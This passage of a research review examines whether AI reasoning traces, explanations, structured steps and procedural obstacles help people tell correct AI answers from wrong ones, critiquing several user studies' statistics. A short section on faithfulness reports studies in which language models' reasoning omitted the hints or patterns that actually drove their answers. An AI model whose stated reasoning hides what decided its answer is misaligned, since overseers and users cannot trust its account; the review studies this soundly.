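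The statistical tests in the appendix compare other groups only with the two-sided group. People who saw only the answer judged 53.1% of answers correctly, significantly fewer than the 60.4% in the two-sided group (p = 0.032). People who read a one-sided explanation accepted significantly more wrong answers than the two-sided group did (p = 0.017). The full-trace and two-sided groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.93). The appendix reports no test of the full trace against the answer alone, which would show whether traces help.

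These two significant results come from twelve tests of people's judgements and were not corrected for the number of tests. The first result also depends on the method, since a simpler calculation in the same appendix puts the accuracy difference between −2.6 and 17.0 points, a range that includes zero.

The study therefore doesn't establish that any of these texts helped, or that traces did harm. It suggests that such texts are unlikely to help much when readers can't solve the problem themselves. Even the best groups were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

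Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or couldn't solve the problem. When they said they couldn't solve it, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full trace, 56.7% with the two-sided text and 46.7% with the answer alone. In Chen and colleagues' theory, an explanation doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the task. These participants had studied the subjects at school, though, so they could perhaps recognise a strange step in a solution they couldn't have produced themselves.

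### When readers found the text helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided texts, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. This ranking is odd, because the full trace was the only one of these texts that R1 generated while working out its answer. The second model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards from the question and the answer, without seeing the trace.

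The published percentages make it possible to work out how people judged the answers when they found a text helpful and when they didn't.

| Text | Did the reader find it helpful? | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 4 |
| Full trace | No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 30 |
| Arguments for and against | Yes | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 27 |
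| Arguments for and against | No | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 | 2 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer that came with one, right or wrong. Most of the full trace's success came from cases where people did not find it helpful. In those cases, they rejected most of the answers, especially the wrong ones.

Participants rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so this doesn't show that a feeling of understanding caused them to accept wrong answers. Someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong might have called the trace unhelpful for that reason. Still, a trace that makes sense to a reader is weak evidence that the answer is right, since participants found the traces helpful for 62 of 100 correct answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones.

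When the text gave arguments for and against an answer, the pattern was reversed, and people were good at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the text helpful. Palod and colleagues believe that two-sided text works differently, and this result supports them better than the overall scores do. But the groups who found the text unhelpful are very small, and the analysis is only descriptive. Other researchers had already tried presenting arguments for and against an answer, with mixed results.

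### Finding a planted mistake

The layout of a reasoning text may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve school arithmetic problems, fact questions and logic puzzles in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted a single mistake in some of the texts. Fifty students each saw texts in every format and either picked the step with a mistake or said there was none. The students also rated the formats on other problems and chose the one they found most helpful overall.

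| Format | Most helpful overall, of 50 people | Mistake noticed | Right step picked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Sub-questions answered in order | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
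| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The remaining five people saw no difference between the formats. A false alarm means someone reported a mistake in a text that had none. The fourth column leaves out people who noticed nothing or couldn't name a step.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check answers better with plain steps. The evidence for better checking is mixed. People picked the right step in 95.5% of cases with plain steps and 57.1% with a plan, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p is about 0.004 on a simple test, although the paper doesn't report a test). But people did almost as well with sub-questions, at 90.5%. Plain steps also had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 7.7% compared with 19.2% for plans, but those rates represent two false alarms and five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

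Students preferred plans by only 13 votes to 11, and they also disagreed about which format suited particular uses. Sixteen said sub-questions best helped them evaluate a solution critically, while six chose plain steps. Plain steps got the most votes for making wrong steps easy to detect, and the highest average ratings for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and willingness to rely on the reasoning (4.04). So students located mistakes best in the format they found clearest, whereas participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment were worst at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they saw the traces they found helpful.

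Format affected whether people could locate a mistake much more than whether they noticed it. They noticed 92% to 96% of mistakes in every format, including the direct answers, which evidently contained some working because people could point to a faulty step. A plan may make a mistake harder to locate because it mentions an operation before the solution carries it out, so a reader could blame the wrong passage, but this is a guess. The formats also weren't perfectly matched. In the fact questions, for instance, Lim and colleagues planted mistakes only in the sub-question and template formats.

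The students also said they would be more likely to verify a direct answer than one in any other format. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify the reasoning) to 5 (would not), direct answers averaged 1.84 and the other formats between 2.30 and 2.64. Showing steps may therefore make people less inclined to check an answer, even if it also makes the answer easier to check. However, these were only stated intentions, and the instructions for the error task had already told people to look for mistakes.

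### Steps designed for checking

A designer could go further and structure the text so that readers can check each step separately. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built such a system, arguing that dense text overloads working memory. Each step includes its goal, assumed facts and result. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it depends on. If the reader corrects a step, the language model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the later ones.

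Schröppel analyzed results from 80 people after removing those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the screen. The participants judged two correct and two wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and tried to correct any mistakes. One group saw the structured steps and the other saw the model's ordinary step-by-step text.

| | Structured steps (37 people) | Ordinary text (43 people) |
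|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one wrong answer | 13 (35%) | 24 (56%) |

People found the structured version significantly easier and more useful, but their trust hardly differed. Schröppel used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. The result for usefulness would probably not have been significant on an ordinary two-sided test.

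Their judgements were six points less accurate, but the difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 5. The last row of the table is based on the number of people in Schröppel's analysis of corrections, which left out anyone who never recognised a mistake. The difference between 35% and 56% narrowly misses significance in a simple test. The study therefore gives no sign that structure helped people catch errors, and some reason to suspect that it hindered them.

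One possible reason is that the structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, because each step had to repeat the context a reader would need. Schröppel suggests the extra length may have cancelled the benefit of the structure. Given Steyvers and colleagues' result, people may also have taken the longer text as a sign of a better answer.

Schröppel's experiment and Lim and colleagues' both used school arithmetic, but Schröppel's participants missed far more mistakes. Lim and colleagues planted mistakes in otherwise correct solutions, whereas Schröppel used real mistakes by a model that solves about 95% of such problems. The problems such a model gets wrong may be ambiguous or contain a trap, which can mislead readers too. Planted mistakes may therefore make checking look easier than it is in practice, although the two experiments also differed in their participants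 and instructions.

### Which step influenced which

People may also read a trace to learn how the model reached its answer. To do that, they need some idea of which steps mattered, and readers often disagree about this. Lim and colleagues asked students which step was most important to the final answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

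*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) compared readers' opinions about reasoning traces with the effects of removing sentences from them. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had produced the traces for school mathematics problems.

1. Choose a target sentence in the trace.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave everything else before the target in place.
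3. Have the model generate the target sentence again, with no randomness in its choice of words.
4. If the new sentence means something different, count the deleted sentence as an influence on the target.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target and what the target had changed to. Participants had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the only one whose removal had changed the target. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

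One question shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The second option is correct, though most readers would probably choose the restatement. When the "Hmm" sentence, which seems empty, was removed, the model wrote about what it should find first instead of writing the target sentence.

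This result is weaker evidence against readers' judgment than it seems. The 60 metres also appears in the question, so the model could still find the number after the restatement was deleted. Deleting one of two mentions of a fact can leave the next sentence unchanged even if the solution depends on that fact. A reader who picked the restatement would have been wrong about the effect of deleting it, but it was reasonable to think that it supported the next sentence. The test also looked only at individual sentences. A different next sentence might still lead to the same final answer, and the participants never had to judge whether an answer was correct.

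The experiment shows that a reasoning text is a poor guide to what caused each step in it. An auditor might dismiss "let me break this down" as filler and assume that the model's next step came from the facts just before it, and in at least some cases the auditor would be wrong. Readers' education and experience with AI made no difference to how well they did.

### Traces that are useful to models

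Developers have models write reasoning traces mainly because the intermediate text improves the models' answers, not so that people can read it. They can also use one model's traces to train another. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that work best for training are also the easiest for people to follow.

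Researchers trained four small language models to answer questions about when events happened from a passage of facts. Each training example paired a correct answer with one of four kinds of text: R1's reasoning traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote from them, or short texts from a simple program that picked out the relevant facts. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The program's texts were among the least effective.

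People rated the texts in almost the opposite order. Each kind of text was rated by a separate group of 25 people, who read five examples and scored them from 1 to 5. R1's traces scored around 3.4 on whether the reader could follow the reasoning, while the program's texts scored between 4.5 and 4.9. Readers also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31) and more frustrating. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users.

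That advice goes further than the ratings justify. The raters said how well they understood the text, but no one tested their understanding or whether they could spot a wrong answer. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, all three of whom come from the other team or its laboratory, readers rated R1's full traces least helpful but told right answers from wrong ones at least as well with them as with anything else. A messy trace that goes back over its own steps may be unpleasant to read and still contain signs of trouble that a tidy explanation leaves out.

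Readers agreed strongly that the program's texts helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, although the program had written them by looking up the relevant facts. Palod and colleagues' participants likewise gave the highest ratings to explanations that R1 hadn't written. In both experiments, people seem to have rated how well the text supported the answer, even when asked about how the model reached it.

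The difference between raw and edited traces also helps reconcile these ratings with Lim and colleagues' results. The plain steps that students found easiest to understand in that study were short solutions, about four steps long, that GPT-5 wrote for display, while R1's traces are long and repetitive. A finding about one kind of reasoning text may not apply to the other, and users of commercial chatbots often see a summary that differs from both.

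### Whether traces are faithful

A readable reasoning text can leave out what decided the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

Models trained to reason at length have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. In many of the tests, the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in less than 20% of the cases where the model used it. Experiments like these show that traces can leave out important influences, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, without planted hints. The models tested date from early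 2025 or before, so the rates may be different for current ones.

The soundness of a trace was also only loosely connected to the correctness of the answer in experiments that Palod and colleagues cite. In some of them, models trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. The experimenters used faulty traces deliberately, so commercial models may behave differently. But a reader can't assume that a mistake in the trace means the answer is wrong, or that a trace without obvious mistakes means it is right.

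Fok and Weld's view implies that an unfaithful trace matters mainly to readers who want to know why the model gave an answer, and much less to those who only want to check it. Readers can't rely on their impression of the text to notice that a trace is unfaithful. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues found that people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

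## Does making people compare evidence or think first reduce mistaken acceptance?

If people accept wrong answers because they hardly look at the explanation, a better explanation may change very little. Changing the procedure might have more effect, for example by having the loan officer decide on an application before she sees the classifier's output. The three views give different reasons to expect this to work. If explanations help by following human reasoning, people who think harder should get more out of them. If explanations mainly change attitudes, people who think more should be less swayed by an impressive display and accept fewer outputs. Fok and Weld would expect extra thought to catch errors only where people have a way to find them.

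### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Medicine already has procedures of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt a doctor's quick judgement with, for example, a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis or an instruction to rule out one alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers in the US photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

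A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in each meal and suggested replacements for the one with the most carbohydrate. It showed how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar the flavour would be. The AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, and suggest replacing the broccoli.

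Some participants saw this advice at once. Others had to do one of three things before seeing it: make both choices, wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image, or press a button to ask for the advice. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove. The last row is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after an obstacle |
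|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The obstacles cut overreliance by 16 points. With them, people found the right ingredient three times as often when the AI was wrong. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, because people also followed fewer correct suggestions. People who had no AI still did far better on the meals it got wrong, so the obstacles restored less than half of the accuracy lost to its mistakes.

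The improvement mostly disappears if one counts the whole swap, both the ingredient and its replacement. People copied wrong swaps in full 30% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 26% of the time when they saw it after an obstacle, a difference that could be due to chance. By the same calculation as before, they copied correct swaps about 46% and 41% of the time, respectively. People who took the AI's advice wholesale seem to have kept doing so despite the obstacles.

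The experiment is good evidence that lack of thought was part of the problem, because the explanation stayed the same and only the procedure changed. It is weaker evidence that people made better use of the explanation. No participants faced an obstacle and then saw a suggestion without an explanation, so they may have just relied more on their own look at the plate. They could also spot the mistake themselves, since the AI's list left out something visible in the photograph. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives designers little guidance on which to choose.

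*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations that require some work from the user. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. They received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks, people who make the effort can find the mistake unaided, so this too is a favourable setting.

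### People who enjoy thinking and people who don't

Making people think before they accept an AI's answer could help some people more than others. "Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into two groups at the median score.

| | High: advice at once | High: after an obstacle | Low: advice at once | Low: after an obstacle |
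|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right swap when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

They conclude that the obstacles mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking, and worry that such designs could widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less. The data suggest this but don't establish it. Gains in finding the right ingredient were significant in both groups, at 21 points in one and 17 in the other. For the whole swap, people who enjoy thinking gained nine points, which was significant, and the others gained three, which was not. But a significant gain in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ significantly, and with standard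 errors of about two points on each figure, the difference between the two gains could be chance.

Surprisingly, the people who enjoy thinking followed wrong advice more often. The others made more mistakes of their own, choosing an ingredient that was neither right nor the AI's suggestion in 38% of cases, compared with 16% for those who enjoy thinking. A low rate of overreliance can therefore come from confusion as well as from good judgement.

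Lai and colleagues cited research in which explanations made tasks less satisfying for people who dislike effortful thinking. In this experiment, however, only people who like effortful thinking reported significantly less trust in the system and significantly less desire to use it after an obstacle. Perhaps they resented being made to think carefully when they believed they already were, though the researchers didn't ask them.

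Over the whole sample, the obstacles made the system seem more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Trust and willingness to use it fell slightly, but not significantly. Higher trust and greater liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues compare this to a 2019 teaching experiment in which students learned more from demanding lessons but thought they had learned more from passive ones.

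### Arguments for both sides, and the passages themselves

An obstacle gives people time but no new information. Miller's proposal would add information by having the system give evidence for and against each option. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this on fact-checking. Each of 80 online workers judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

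Five groups of 16 people took part. The first had no help, and the second read the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, nearly 1,900 words. The third read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had received the same paragraphs and was right about 78% of the claims. The fourth read two texts by the model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth had both the explanation and the paragraphs.

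| What people saw | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |

The groups with only paragraphs or with arguments for both sides did not see the model's verdict, so for them the columns sort the claims by whether the model had got them right. People who saw only the explanation were about as accurate overall as those who saw only the paragraphs (74% and 73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly less than half the time. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably weren't checking doubtful ones more carefully.

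Showing people arguments for both sides significantly raised their accuracy on claims the model got wrong, from 35% to 56%, but also significantly lowered it on claims the model judged correctly, from 87% to 73%. An example helps explain the drop. One false claim stated that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in wins, when he ranks fifth. When asked to argue that the claim was true, the model wrote that he ranks third. Readers who had only the two arguments to go on were left with conflicting assertions.

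In this group, about 42% of people's comments on how they decided were about which side was more convincing. Another 27% mentioned that both texts supported the same answer, because the model had failed to argue for the other one. That failure was a useful clue for readers, but a stronger model might argue either side fluently and so remove it. Readers of Palod and colleagues' two-sided texts, written for exam problems, were likewise right only about 60% of the time.

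The paragraphs came from outside the model, and most people who had them alongside the explanation used them to catch its errors. When people who had only the explanation caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on sources and inconsistencies. Even with the paragraphs on screen, a wrong explanation may have led people towards the wrong answer. People who had both judged 43% of the model's mistakes correctly, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

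Across all the groups, Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people took and how often they were right (0.099), so time spent was a poor measure of care. Among those who saw only the explanation, people who took longer tended to do worse, perhaps because they found the task hard.

### What caution costs

Suppose people judge 100 claims, and the model is right about 78 of them. At the rates in the table, replacing its explanation with arguments for both sides would help people avoid about five more of its mistakes, but they would also misjudge about eleven more claims that it got right. Total accuracy would fall from about 76% to 69%. Arguments for both sides would raise total accuracy only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. The experiment used a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on such claims, so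 the same degree of caution would reduce accuracy by more. Presenting both sides could still be worthwhile where accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found this kind of trade-off in a larger experiment. Four hundred people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer about relying on it, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. These changes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires following correct advice. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice.

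Everyone in that experiment had answered alone first, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' obstacles, so the result shows what the interventions add when people have already thought about the question. A disclaimer is a general warning to be careful, without details about what to check. Reading one gives someone who can't solve a logic problem no better way to judge the advice.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach a similar view of warnings in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Their review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can do any one of these without the others. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing how much particular false statements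 influenced them.

Blanchard and colleagues find more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments on three kinds of task, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts this, because writing the description requires comparing the model's outputs with the truth. A bank could tell its officers that the classifier is often wrong about self-employed applicants, so that they know which refusals to recheck.

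### Evidence on the same screen

People can compare an answer with evidence only if they look at the evidence, and they often don't. When Kim and colleagues' language model listed links to its sources, participants clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence next to the answer instead. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third had no explanation.

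Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the group without explanations, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% in the other groups, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. When asked what they had based a decision on, people named the evidence 68% of the time, the explanation 52%, the verdict itself 41%, the model's certainty 31% and their own knowledge 20%.

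| | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People told correct verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence for this, but the experiment can't confirm that because every group had the evidence. It shows only that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can open the evidence with a click. There were just four correct verdicts and four wrong ones, so how well people told them apart also depends on which claims the researchers chose.

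The task also encouraged caution, because participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, and there was no penalty for choosing research. In an early trial, people had to say whether each claim was true and had no time limit. They concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. The wording of the decision may therefore affect what people look at as much as the explanation does.

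People can still take shortcuts when they read evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several trusted documents more when they contained statistics, much as participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study trusted a robot that displayed numbers.

The results on trust are harder to interpret because the published correlations between trust and following the system conflict. Across all participants, the correlation is 0.425, the same figure that appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints this experiment as a chapter. But within each of the three groups, the correlation is negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. The pooled correlation could have the opposite sign only if the groups' averages differed a good deal, and the groups did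 not differ significantly in either trust or reliance, so one set of figures is probably a mistake. The positive one is more plausible, since a participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

### Questions that come before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask users a question or two before answering, which also makes people stop and think, but about their own preferences. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect which answers people accept. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock. Each task had three firm requirements, and two of the three answers each person received broke one of them. For example, the user needed the lock installed within a week, but the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. Anyone could catch the mistake by rereading the requirements,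 which stayed on the screen.

Half of the participants first answered two questions, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, and the assistant's recommendation followed their preferences.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
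| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Answering the assistant's questions made people more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Some of this increase was a real benefit, because the answers suited people better and they asked for fewer changes for reasons of taste. But personalising the answers did not make their mistakes any less serious. People accepted 60% of wrong answers when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 43% when it concerned something else, close to the 39% accepted by people who had answered no questions.

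Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it. Another possible explanation is that the recommendation visibly followed their choice on that topic, and the experiment can't separate the two. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire on trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

This limits what one can conclude from the meal experiment. Doing something before seeing the AI's answer does not by itself make people more critical. Someone who has chosen an ingredient can compare that choice with the AI's answer, whereas stating a preference mainly gives people a reason to feel understood. Participants' accounts of their own habits were also a poor guide to their behavior. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI, yet the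 group as a whole accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Better discrimination or just less acceptance

The table shows these changes in percentage points. Discrimination is again the gap between the two acceptance rates. Where people did not see the model's verdict, "accepted" means their answer matched it.

| Change | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
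| Obstacle before advice, ingredient only (Buçinca and colleagues) | −5 | −16 | +11 |
| Obstacle before advice, whole swap (Buçinca and colleagues) | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| Paragraphs instead of an explanation (Si and colleagues) | −8 | −19 | +11 |
| Paragraphs added to an explanation (Si and colleagues) | 0 | −8 | +8 |
| Both sides instead of one explanation (Si and colleagues) | −14 | −21 | +7 |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | +15 | +13 | +2 |

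The papers test acceptance of correct and wrong answers separately, so they give no significance tests for the last column. In the fact-checking experiment, the margin of error on each change in discrimination is roughly 15 to 20 points, larger than any of the gains.

The most promising changes let people compare the AI's answer with something that did not come from the AI, either their own look at the plate or paragraphs from Wikipedia. Arguments for both sides came from the same model as the verdict, and they mainly made people agree with the verdict less. The interventions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also reduced acceptance of the AI's advice without generally improving people's choices about when to rely on it. Clarifying questions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

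The more promising changes also took longer. For a loan officer with forty files a day, a 30-second wait before each output would add 20 minutes a day, and reading source documents as fast as Si and colleagues' participants did would add an hour. Clarifying questions did little to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but people spent less time reviewing each answer and were more satisfied. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction would therefore tend to choose the design that leads users to accept more mistakes.

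Buçinca and colleagues propose using the obstacles only for the few decisions where they are likely to change the outcome. For instance, a bank could make its officers decide first only when the classifier's confidence is low. That would limit the extra work for officers, but it would not address mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.
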